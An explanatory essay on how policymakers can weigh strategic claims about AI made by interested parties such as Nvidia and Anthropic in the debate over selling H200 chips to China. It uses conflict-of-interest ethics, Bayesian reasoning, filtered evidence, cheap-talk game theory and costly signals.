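# How to weigh claims about AI strategy from people who stand to profit

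## Who has a stake, and how a stake can distort a claim

Governments that make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) get much of their information from companies, investors and research groups whose income depends on that policy. An *interested party* is a person or organisation that gains or loses money depending on what a policymaker decides. A *strategic claim* is a statement about rivals, threats, technology or the effects of a policy, offered as a reason to choose that policy, such as the claim that China will soon make good AI chips of its own or that a safety law would drive AI companies abroad. Policymakers need to listen to interested parties, because many of the people who know most about chips and models work for the companies that sell them, but must decide how far to believe what they hear. Medicine faced the same problem earlier, over drug trials and cigarettes.

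The argument over selling AI chips to China has an interested party on each side. Export controls are legal limits on selling certain goods abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips to China. The United States introduced these controls in 2022, tightened them later, and in January 2026 began to consider licences case by case for one powerful chip, the H200.

The H200 comes from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, lobbied for months before the January change, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang argued that a ban on sales would not keep powerful AI out of Chinese hands, because China already had energy, chips and half the world's AI researchers. He said a ban would instead push Chinese developers onto hardware from Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese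 rival, and AI models around the world might then come to run best on Chinese chips. Nvidia had a great deal of money at stake. *Nvidia went from 95% market share in China to 0%* (Ma, 2025) reported Huang's account of how the controls had affected Nvidia's business in China. Huang also owned about 3.61% of the company, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026).

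Anthropic, the American lab that makes the Claude models, wanted the chip sales to China stopped. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called them "a big mistake" in January 2026, in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) had already urged the government to keep and strengthen the controls. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei argued that China cannot make enough chips at home, so without American ones it cannot build stronger models than the United States, and that an authoritarian government with the strongest models could win permanent military superiority. This position, too, suits the company's business, because a Chinese lab with fewer chips is a weaker competitor. Anthropic sells access to models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) it keeps to itself,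 while some Chinese labs publish theirs for anyone to use. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that one of these open-weight models, Kimi K3, came near American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November, days after Huang resigned, the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. Nvidia may have had less at stake by then. Beijing had restricted imports of the H200, and about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to Reuters reporting published by AsiaOne.

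Each company's position matched its business, but that alone doesn't show that either position is wrong. Whether to sell H200s to China is close to a yes-or-no question, and companies stand to profit from either answer, so a rule that claims are false when the speaker has a stake would reject both answers. It is also hard to tell whether the belief or the business came first. Selling chips may persuade people that selling chips is good for the country, but people who already think so may be the ones who go into the trade, just as people who already worry about AI may join a lab that warns about it. Whether Huang was right about Chinese chipmaking depends on what Chinese factories can produce.

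Interested parties also accuse each other of self-interest. Huang asked Patel why one layer of the AI industry should lose an entire market to benefit another. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), from People's Daily Online, attributes Amodei's proposals to commercial interests and fear of competition. The outlet is state media for China, whose companies the proposals would hurt, but its accusation could still be correct.

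### What counts as a conflict of interest

A *conflict of interest* is a situation in which a second interest, such as money, could sway a judgment that is supposed to serve another purpose. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, quote and defend the US Institute of Medicine's definition, which begins with "a set of circumstances that creates a risk". A judge who owns shares in the defendant's company has a conflict of interest before ruling on anything, and still has one if every ruling is sound. So showing that someone has a conflict does not show that their judgment is biased.

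By this definition, a company that argues openly for its own sales has an interest but not much of a conflict. Selling Nvidia's chips was Huang's job. The conflict is more serious when listeners rely on an interested speaker to judge what is good for the country. A think-tank fellow who testifies on export controls while a chipmaker pays for the fellow's programme has a conflict of interest, and so does an official who drafts a rule while holding shares in a company it covers.

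Researchers in medicine disagree about whether interests other than money should count. Those who would include them point out that a scientist may want fame, promotion or the success of a favourite theory as much as a fee. In 2005 a Scottish judge, Lord Nimmo Smith, went further in *McTear v. Imperial Tobacco Limited*, a case brought by a lifelong smoker. Imperial Tobacco had paid its expert witnesses well, while the plaintiff's experts had worked for nothing. The judge found the paid experts less biased, reasoning that the unpaid ones had dedicated their careers to the research in question. Many journals have also widened their rules, and in one survey 57% of the core clinical journals required authors to disclose at least one kind of non-financial conflict.

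Bero and Grundy think that treating a scientist's training, ambitions or convictions as conflicts of interest confuses the issue. They argue that a scientist cannot get rid of a training in chemistry the way a shareholder can sell shares. They add that a sponsor's money favours a known side, whereas a scientist can become famous on either side of a question, and that sponsorship can spread one view through a whole field, which a single researcher's convictions rarely do. They do count close personal relationships as conflicts, but they warn that a wide definition can end up helping the people with the money. They cite an analysis of experts who were recused from decisions of US Food and Drug Administration advisory committees over "intellectual conflicts of interest". Each recusal led to a decision that favoured industry, and none of the experts had been excluded for supporting a product.

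Their point about direction is weaker in AI policy than in medicine. A given speaker's convictions usually favor particular conclusions, even though convictions in general do not. Anyone who has read ten papers by a China hawk can guess the conclusion of the next, so a listener deciding how far to trust one speaker has good reason to ask about beliefs as well as income. Their point about scale is stronger, because a company can pay fifty more people to argue for its view and a lone believer cannot.

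### Four routes from money to a distorted claim

The crudest way a stake can distort a claim is by leading someone to lie. A chipmaker might tell a congressional committee that none of its products reach a forbidden buyer, while its own sales records show that they do. A leaked record or an investigator can expose the lie, and many executives who push their company's interest hard still will not lie for it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, a blog commentary on Huang's interview, argues that he makes bad, self-serving arguments but does not often say things he knows to be false. That is only an opinion about Huang, but the distinction between self-serving arguments and deliberate lies is useful.

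Motivated reasoning can be sincere, in which case there is no lie to expose. A sales director whose bonus depends on sales to China might read two forecasts of Chinese chip output. The director accepts the high forecast, which implies that export controls are pointless, but reads the low one carefully and finds three flaws. The high forecast may have five, but the director never looked for them. An employee with shares in an AI lab can do the same with two forecasts of how dangerous the next Chinese model will be.

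A speaker can also mislead by choosing which true facts to report. According to Bero and Grundy, the tobacco industry did this for decades by paying for research that supported its interests, suppressing research that did not, and passing its material to the press and policymakers. Speakers in the chip debate can also be selective. To show that China could make its own chips, Huang told Patel that Huawei had just had the largest year in its history and had shipped "millions" of them. Patel said that a leading Huawei chip had a third to a half of the H200's performance. Both statements could be accurate, but an official who heard only Huang's would have a very different idea of what a ban could achieve from one who heard only Patel's.

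The remaining route is for a sponsor to find researchers who already hold a helpful view and fund more of their work. Bero and Grundy report that Coca-Cola's sponsorship of public health research turned the study of obesity towards physical activity and away from nutrition. That could happen without any scientist distorting a result, as long as the money went to people who were already studying exercise.

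Funding can mislead the public even when every speaker is honest. Suppose 100 researchers study a policy, 50 in favour and 50 against, and each publishes one report a year. A company then funds 20 of the supporters, who hire assistants and publish four reports a year each. Supporters now publish 110 reports a year (80 from the funded researchers and 30 from the rest), while opponents still publish 50. About 69% of the reports favour the policy, although the researchers remain evenly split. A journalist who asked the funded researchers whether the money had changed their minds would not discover the distortion, because they supported the policy before they were funded.

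### Who gains from what in AI policy

Nvidia and Anthropic are only two of the interested parties. The table lists the main kinds of party and the decisions that typically help or hurt each.

| Interested party | Gains from | Loses from |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Licences to sell abroad; public spending on computing | Export controls; duties to track chips after sale |
| AI labs | Limits on foreign rivals; government contracts; safety rules that rivals find harder to meet | Costly safety rules; limits on selling their own models abroad |
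| Venture investors | Light rules for start-ups; free use of open models | Liability or licensing rules that lower the value of their companies |
| Cloud companies | Plentiful chips; permits for data centres at home and abroad | Limits on which customers may rent their chips |
| Think tanks and their donors | Grants (the think tank); policies that help the donor's business (the donor) | Findings that put off a donor |
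| Philanthropies with holdings in labs | Policies that raise the value of those shares | Policies that lower it, perhaps including some that their own grantees propose |
| Government agencies | Threats that justify a bigger budget | Evidence that a threat is small |

Real organisations often fit several rows, or both sides of one. Nvidia has invested in Anthropic, as eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) noted when Amodei attacked the chip sales. Nvidia therefore profits if Anthropic does well, even though Anthropic wants Nvidia's Chinese market closed. Anthropic has also been subject to export controls itself, which the US government placed on its most advanced models and which CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* discusses.

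Labs with similar stakes do not always take similar positions, either, so a lab's main product alone is not a reliable guide to what it will support. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all depend on selling closed models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), yet Google and OpenAI signed a letter in July 2026 urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models and Anthropic did not. They were on different sides again in September. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, asked Congress to drop three export-control bills, and that Anthropic, which supported all three, left the group. Google also makes AI chips and rents out computing, which may explain part of the difference.

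Labs that warn of danger have a stake in their warnings. A warning about what the next model can do also advertises the model, and a lab that already runs safety tests would spend less on compulsory testing than a rival that doesn't. In his July statement, Amodei asks for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models. He also opposes banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, though he acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. Turning down that protection counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, but the chip controls it supports would also hold back the Chinese labs that make those models.

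Government bodies belong in the table because their budgets give them a financial stake. Amodei cited the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment in support of the chip controls. It found that other powers' progress in AI was challenging American advantages. The agencies may well be right, but they, like the lab, have something to gain from an alarming answer. A policymaker who counts the two as separate sources should keep that in mind.

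### Prior probability and likelihood ratio

A listener can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a claim should change their belief. The *prior probability* is how likely the listener thinks the claim is before hearing the speaker make it. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the speaker is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

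Suppose an official thinks there is a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that Chinese firms will match Nvidia's chips within three years. An engineer with no stake says they will. The official estimates that such an engineer would say this 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 6. The odds become 6 to 3, and the probability rises to 67%. Now suppose the claim comes instead from a chip company's lobbyist, who can use it to argue against export controls and would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 3 and the probability rises to 33%.

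The calculation is the same whether the lobbyist would be lying when the claim is false or would sincerely believe it. The stake also never turns the statement into evidence for the opposite. If the lobbyist would say the same thing equally often whatever the facts, the ratio is 1 and the official's estimate stays at 25%. The least reliable number is the 60%, which is a guess about the lobbyist's honesty and judgment. If the official had put it at 20%, the ratio would be 4.5 and the lobbyist's word would have raised the probability to 60%, nearly as far as the engineer's did.

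This method is harder to apply when a sponsor funds people who already agree with it. Each funded researcher may be as honest as the engineer, but the ratio should be lower if the sponsor decides which researchers the official hears from. The official then has to ask how likely the sponsor was to find someone who held the helpful view even if that view was false. In a large field this is almost certain, so the ratio falls towards 1.

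All these calculations are for a claim made without supporting evidence. If the lobbyist also hands over production figures from Chinese factories, the official has something to check, although the lobbyist may have left other figures out.

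## The view that arguments should be judged without regard to who makes them

Some people would tell the official to ignore the lobbyist's stake and look only at the production figures. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor-in-chief of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued for the same approach to drug trials in a 2012 editorial called "Believe the Data". An experiment had just found that doctors were only half as willing to prescribe a drug when industry, rather than the US government, had funded its trial, even if the methods were the same. Drazen thought this was a mistake, and that doctors should go by "the quality of the information conveyed in the full study report" (quoted in an NEJM blog post, 2012). BioCentury's *NEJM editor* (2012) put the position more bluntly, saying that doctors should judge a trial by its design and not by its sponsor.

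### The case for ignoring the speaker

The view starts from the fact that an argument's validity and soundness don't depend on who makes it. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A calculation that is correct when a retired engineer presents it is also correct when a chip lobbyist does.

Logicians have names for the mistake of judging a claim by its source. In a *circumstantial ad hominem*, someone rejects a position because it serves the interests of the person who holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose own studies show that their factories' pollution is within the law. Critics may dismiss the studies as self-serving, but the measurements could still be right. The *genetic fallacy* is the broader mistake of judging a belief by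 where it came from. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), which credits the term to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, illustrates it with an argument against smoking bans on the ground that the Nazis had one, though that fact has no bearing on how harmful smoking is.

Accusations about motive are also easy to make. In a 2019 Slate Star Codex post, *Caution On Bias Arguments*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander listed some against both sides of a debate about colonising the Moon. Supporters have watched decades of science fiction, and defence companies want the contracts. Opponents may dislike technology, or have no patience with a project that takes years to produce results. Alexander added that people mostly notice the biases that hurt their own side. When experimenters showed partisans a video meant to be neutral on Israel and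 Palestine, each side thought it favoured the other.

A stake can count in a speaker's favour. Alexander imagines a plumber and a teacher debating a pay cut for teachers. The teacher has more reason to be biased, but may also be better informed. Nvidia, likewise, knows better than most what its Chinese customers could buy instead of its chips. Listeners can therefore stress Nvidia's financial interest or its knowledge, depending on whether they want to believe it.

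This is a good reason to ignore vague charges of bias, but a weaker reason to ignore financial interests. Alexander makes exceptions that cover much of AI policy. He thinks it fair to point out a bias if it is news to the listener, if someone can measure it, or if a less biased source is available. One of his examples is a drug company's study of its own drug. A chipmaker's grant to a think tank is similar because, unlike a dislike of technology, it is a documented fact with a sum attached.

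C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, objected that talk of motives replaces the work of showing that a claim is wrong. He made the argument in a paper he read to the Oxford Socratic Club, which appeared in print in June 1944, according to SuperSummary's *God in the Dock*. Lewis called the vice Bulverism, after an imaginary inventor. A Bulverist assumes that an opponent is wrong and then explains how the opponent became so silly. In a passage reprinted by Futility Closet (2023), Lewis insisted that you must "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why". He compared this to checking a sum, which you do by going through the addition, not by guessing what answer someone hoped for. Similarly, a committee won't learn whether export controls work by spending an hour on Jensen Huang's shareholding, and it will have an hour less to examine Chinese factory output.

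### Screening off

Drazen and Lewis both assume a listener who can go through the working. Probability theory gives an exact condition under which such a listener may forget the speaker. One fact *screens off* another from a claim if, once you know the first, learning the second does not change the probability of the claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, has applied the idea to arguments and the people who make them:

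P(claim | argument, speaker) = P(claim | argument)

The probability of a claim given both the argument and the speaker's identity equals its probability given the argument alone when the listener can check every step. Until then, the speaker's identity is useful. People who know a subject tend to have good reasons for what they say about it, so a specialist's word is evidence that good reasons exist, which a listener no longer needs after checking the reasons directly.

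A lobbyist might publish a calculation of how many AI chips a Chinese factory can make (the numbers here are invented for illustration). The factory processes 5,000 silicon wafers a month, or 60,000 a year. Each wafer has room for 60 chips, for a total of 3.6 million, but only 40% of them work, which leaves 1.44 million. Each working chip has 40% of the performance of an Nvidia H200, so a year's output is equivalent to 576,000 H200s.

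An official can rerun this calculation on a phone and change the inputs. If only 20% of the chips work, the answer drops to 288,000. If the official saw only the final figure, an engineer with no stake would be more believable than the lobbyist. But if the official can see the working and trace every input to a public record, the figure deserves equal belief whichever of them presents it.

In practice, the speaker's identity is rarely completely irrelevant. Yudkowsky concedes that a real authority is more likely to know of any contrary evidence, and that judging a step in an argument can take decades of experience. The 5,000 wafers, for example, might be the most the factory could process rather than the number it does process. An engineer would probably have asked which it was, but an official might not have.

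### Claims that rest on private information

Whether the official can also check the 5,000 depends on where the lobbyist got it. If it came from satellite photographs and customs data that anyone can buy, the official can check it. If it came from an unnamed customer, the official can check the multiplication but has to take the 5,000 on trust. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes argument from testimony on the grounds that a liar's argument may be valid even though the liar's testimony deserves little credit.

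Much of what interested parties tell governments about AI is testimony. A chipmaker's customer records bear on how many controlled chips reach forbidden buyers through middlemen, which is called *diversion*, but outsiders normally cannot read those records. They usually cannot test a lab's unreleased models either, and intelligence agencies seldom reveal their sources. In these cases an official cannot follow Lewis's advice to work through the sum.

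Yudkowsky discusses a similar problem in *The Genetic Fallacy*. Someone who gets a chess move from the computer Deep Blue cannot search all the positions it searched. Their reason to trust the move is that they understand how the program chooses moves, so the origin of the advice is most of the evidence for it.

The point about logic is still correct here, but the official can't use it to decide how far to believe the lobbyist's "5,000". Klement, a philosopher who has written on the genetic fallacy, thinks reasoning from a belief's origins is far more likely to succeed when it supports the belief than when it counts against it. That fits the wafer case, because the lobbyist's stake makes their word weaker evidence for the number without being evidence against it.

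In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (2010) pointed out that personal attacks can be legitimate. A jury relies on a witness's honesty, for example, so it is often reasonable for a lawyer to challenge that honesty in cross-examination. To judge such an attack, Walton proposed asking whether there is good evidence for the accusation, whether character matters in this kind of discussion, and whether the critic wants listeners to reject the claim outright or only to give the speaker's word less weight. He wrote these questions for attacks on character, but they also work for accusations of bias, which he treated as a separate type in *Ad Hominem Arguments*.

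Walton's example of a parent who smokes shows why the last question matters. The parent tells a child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child answers, "You smoke yourself." The child can reasonably doubt the parent's sincerity but would be wrong to reject the whole argument, because the parent may be able to produce medical evidence. An official can likewise give less weight to a chipmaker's word that no chips went astray while still reading the shipping documents it attaches.

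David Hitchcock goes further and argues in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* that there is no such fallacy. He thinks that people who point to a vested interest are warning listeners to scrutinise a claim, not trying to prove it false. One of his examples is a 2005 talk on climate change, in which the speaker showed a slide stating that almost all critics of climate predictions had backers with much to lose from a change of policy. Hitchcock suggested to the speaker by email that this was a warning to scrutinise the critics' arguments, and the speaker replied, "Exactly!" But the example supports Hitchcock's view less than it seems to, because in the question period, before Hitchcock's email, the speaker had said the critics "are not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth". Some of the audience probably took that as a reason to stop listening to the critics.

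### True facts chosen to mislead

Selective reporting can mislead even listeners who check every statement. They receive *filtered evidence*, which is true evidence chosen by someone who leaves out what points the other way. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, uses a biased coin to explain the problem. The coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both equally likely at first. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them.

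Yudkowsky imagines flipping the coin ten times and truthfully reporting that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The same report can be evidence of a bias towards heads or towards tails, depending on the plan for choosing which flips to report. If the plan was to report those three flips whatever they showed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the plan was to report every head, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

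Suppose a consultant who profits from looser export controls studies thirty signs of whether Chinese chip factories will meet a production target, such as new buildings, hiring, machine purchases and the share of chips that work. Each sign has a two-thirds chance of being encouraging if the factories are on course and a one-third chance if they are not. The consultant publishes ten encouraging facts, all true and linked to public records. An official who starts at even odds checks all ten, doubles the odds for each one and ends at 1,024 to 1. Whether those odds are right depends on how the consultant chose the ten facts.

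| How the consultant chose the ten facts | Odds that the factories are on course | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Named ten signs in advance and would have reported them however they turned out | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| Wanted ten encouraging signs and picked them at random from however many there were | about 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| Reported every encouraging sign among the thirty | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |

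The facts in the middle row are weak evidence because a consultant who wanted ten encouraging signs could find them 57% of the time even if the factories were behind. In the bottom row, the other twenty signs were all discouraging. Real signs overlap (a company that puts up a building will also hire people), so real odds would be less extreme.

The official was right about all ten facts and could still be almost certain of something false. Knowing who paid the consultant would have helped the official guess how the consultant chose those facts. The official wouldn't have needed that clue if the consultant had published the list of thirty signs before looking any of them up, and then reported the results for all thirty.

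Drazen's "full study report" has the same gap. A careful reader can judge the design of the trial it describes, but not whether the company ran two other trials without disclosing them. The NEJM post only partly supported Drazen. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a publication critical of the drug industry, attacked the editorial for encouraging doctors to disregard funding despite decades of documented bad behaviour by drug companies. That history is relevant to what the report leaves out, but much less so to whether the trial used a proper control group, which the report should make clear.

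Yudkowsky also warns against the temptation to use filtering as an excuse for ignoring unwelcome arguments. People who know a dispute well have usually heard the best evidence for their own side already, so they have no reason to suspect an opponent of hiding more of it. A chip analyst who has followed all thirty signs for years still has to accept the ten awkward ones, while an official who is new to the subject and has heard only from the consultant should ask about the other twenty.

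### Claims the listener can check

The view holds for claims that rest on public information, if the listener has the skill to check the steps and some way to notice omissions. A lab's complaint that a bill would make every start-up apply for a licence is one such claim, because anyone can read the whole bill. A test score for an open-weight model is another, if the tester publishes all the questions and results, because other people can download the model and rerun the test. The chip calculation qualifies once its inputs are public and it counts every factory.

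Readers cannot judge a lab's description of an unreleased model without regard to who makes it, because they cannot check it themselves. The same is true of a forecast of what the Chinese government will do in five years, which depends on the forecaster's judgment even when every source is public. Interested parties can sometimes make a claim easier to check. A chipmaker could open its sales records to an outside auditor, though an official weighing the chipmaker's claim would then have to trust the auditor.

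## The view that claims should be discounted by the speaker's interest

An official who cannot check a lab's account of an unreleased model still has to decide how much of it to believe. One approach is to use the likelihood ratio, which gives the account less weight the more likely the lab was to offer it even if it were false. A *discount* is how much less a claim changes a listener's belief because of the speaker's interest. It applies only to what the listener has to take on the speaker's word.

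### What a firm's word and its silence are worth

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a foreign rival is ahead in some branch of AI. A domestic firm then announces that the rival is ahead, and the firm would win subsidies if the government became alarmed. The official guesses that the firm would say this 95% of the time if it were true and 60% if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.60, or about 1.6. Multiplying the original odds of 3 to 7 by this ratio raises the probability to about 40%.

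An analyst with nothing to gain might make the same claim 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. That ratio of 8 raises the probability that the claim is true to about 77%. The analyst is less likely than the firm to speak up when the rival is ahead, but rarely raises a false alarm, while the firm often does.

If the firm instead says nothing, the official should also update. The firm would keep quiet 5% of the time if the rival were ahead and 40% of the time if the rival were behind, a ratio of 0.125, so the probability that the rival is ahead falls from 30% to about 5%. Silence changes the official's estimate much more than the announcement did because a firm with this much to gain would rarely fail to raise a true alarm. Silence is evidence only if the firm had an occasion to speak, and a lawyer's advice or a pending merger could also explain it. Still, if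 a company has told Congress every year that China is about to catch up and one year leaves the claim out, a committee should notice.

Some listeners go beyond discounting and treat an interested claim as a reason to believe the opposite. They would be right only if the ratio were below 1, meaning that the firm was more likely to say that the rival is ahead when that is false than when it is true. A stake alone doesn't usually produce that, because a firm that wants subsidies wants them whether or not the rival is ahead, and the claim is easier to defend when it is true. A listener who always believes the opposite is also easy to manipulate, since the firm only has to argue against what it wants.

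An official who has the ratio right can still go wrong by treating repeated claims as independent. If five firms with the same stake made the claim independently, their ratios would multiply to about 10 and raise the probability to 81%, slightly more than the analyst's claim did. But firms in the same trade association often work from the same briefing. If the other four would have repeated whatever the first one said, their claims add no evidence and the official should stay at 40%.

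### How much a biased speaker can convey

The firm in this example either speaks or keeps quiet, but real lobbyists can choose how big a threat to describe. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) worked out how much such a speaker can convey to a listener who knows which way the speaker leans. They studied *cheap talk*, which means statements that the speaker can make without expense or penalty and that the listener cannot check.

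In the simplest version of their model, the truth is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here θ can stand for the size of a foreign threat. The firm knows θ and the official does not. After hearing from the firm, the official chooses a response y, and wants it to equal θ. The firm wants it to equal θ + b, where b is the firm's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the response and the one it wanted:

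official's loss = (y − θ)²

firm's loss = (y − θ − b)²

With a bias of 0.1, the official cannot rely on exact reports. If the official took them at face value, a firm that knew the threat was 0.4 would report 0.5. If the official expected this and subtracted 0.1 from every report, the firm would report 0.6. Subtracting a fixed amount fails because the firm can add it back.

A vaguer kind of report can work. The firm names one of several ranges that the threat might fall in, and the official responds with the middle of that range. For the firm to name the right range every time, a firm whose threat lies exactly on a boundary must be equally content with either answer. That condition makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. If the shortest range has length a, then N ranges have a total length of Na + 2N(N − 1)b, and this must equal 1. Since a has to be greater than zero, N ranges are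 possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

With b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two ranges and 1.2 for three, so the firm can send only two distinguishable messages. It says "low" for threats from 0 to 0.3 and "high" for threats from 0.3 to 1, and the official responds with 0.15 and 0.65 respectively. A firm that knows the threat is 0.25 wants a response of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "low". If the threat is 0.35, the firm wants a response of 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it truthfully says "high".

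These two words still reduce the official's average squared error from about 0.083 to 0.031, a cut of 63%. A firm with a bias of 0.01 could send seven distinguishable messages. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the firm cannot credibly distinguish even two ranges, so the official learns nothing from what it says.

In the model, officials have a reason to distrust precision. If a lobbyist with a large stake says that a rival is "seven months behind" and nobody can check it, the official should take this to mean only "not far behind". The firm also loses by this, since its average loss is about 0.04 with two messages but would be 0.01 if the official could rely on exact reports. It therefore has a reason to make its claims checkable. Economists study checkable claims separately, in what they call disclosure games.

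Real speakers may be more honest than the ones in the model, who have no objection to lying and no reputation to protect. In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang (2006) had volunteers play a version of the game, and the senders revealed more information than the theory predicts. The model also assumes that the official knows the lobbyist's bias, b, but no one publishes that figure.

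### Statements against interest

A speaker's stake can make a claim more believable if the claim is a *statement against interest*, one that would hurt the speaker if it were believed. Suppose the firm that wants subsidies announces that the rival is far behind. The firm might say this 10% of the time if the claim were true and 1% of the time if it were false, a ratio of 10. The official's confidence that the rival is behind would then rise from 70% to 96%.

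American courts rely on similar reasoning. They normally exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert. Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) makes an exception when the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was strongly against their interest, for example because it could cost them money or expose them to prosecution. The test is whether a reasonable person in the speaker's position would have made the statement only if they believed it. In criminal cases, a statement that exposes the speaker to criminal liability must also be supported by corroborating circumstances that clearly indicate it is trustworthy.

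In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker. Police had found cocaine in a man's rental car, and he told an investigator that he was carrying it for Williamson. A suspect may well mix true admissions with convenient accusations, so admitting to a crime does not make him reliable about who else took part.

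An official can divide up a lab's statements in the same way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes both that AI carries serious risks and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The warning about risk could drive away his company's customers and bring it more regulation. The sentence about authoritarian states does the company no such harm and supports the chip controls it lobbies for, so the official should not treat it as more credible because it appears next to the warning.

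*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, is decent evidence that many people who build these systems are worried, though they gave up little by signing it. They warned that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". This warning may have gone against their financial interest, since AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, which could lose value if progress slowed. But they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the whole frontier, rather than asking their own employers to slow down. Pacing the whole frontier would leave each company's position against its rivals much as it was. Signing alongside more than a thousand colleagues is also less risky than speaking out alone.

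### Costly signals

Speakers can also back a claim with a *costly signal*, an act with a large enough downside to deter someone who does not believe what they say. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence, who argued in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a degree can show employers that a worker is able even if the course taught nothing, as long as the degree is harder for less able workers to get.

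The cost of an act isn't enough to show whether a lab believes what it says. Suppose a reputation for sincerity is worth $100 million to an AI lab, and dropping a group of foreign customers would cost it $150 million. A lab that thinks the customers are harmless would lose $50 million overall by dropping them, so it keeps them. Another lab believes the customers are helping a hostile army and would pay $80 million to avoid that, so it comes out $30 million ahead by dropping them. In this case, we can tell what each lab believes from whether it drops the customers. But if the reputation were worth $200 million, both labs would drop them, and we could no longer tell, even though the act would still cost $150 million.

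An official needs to know both what the speaker gave up and what they got in return. Even a perfect signal shows only that the speaker believes the claim, and people have spent fortunes on things they were wrong about.

### Anthropic's refusals to sell

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from China or other places where it does not sell, wherever those companies operate. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an executive had told the Financial Times the change would cost Anthropic revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars".

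That was a small sacrifice compared with the company's growth. Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, by Anthropic's account, and had reached $5 billion by the time of the limits, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic lands $183 billion valuation, hits $5 billion annual revenue run rate*. If the executive meant $200 million to $300 million a year, Anthropic gave up 4% to 6% of its revenue, or roughly two weeks' growth at that year's pace.

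Anthropic also got something in return for giving up these sales. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the company gave national security as its main reason, because Chinese law can compel firms to share data and work with intelligence services. But it also said that the restricted customers could use *distillation*, training one AI model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities, and then compete with American companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which all build their own AI models, among those that might be affected. A lab with no views on national security might also turn away customers who could copy its product.

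The limits also helped the company's lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that Amodei had already been calling for technology sanctions on China. Continuing to sell to Chinese-owned firms would have been awkward. In February 2026 Anthropic cited the lost sales, which it now put at "several hundred million dollars", as proof that it defends America's lead even against its own short-term interest. The limits are modest evidence that Anthropic believes what it tells Washington about China, but hardly any evidence that it is right.

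Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better signal, because it helped rivals instead of hurting them. The company would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, and objected in particular to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump then said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and that the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) reports that OpenAI and xAI agreed to Pentagon contracts.

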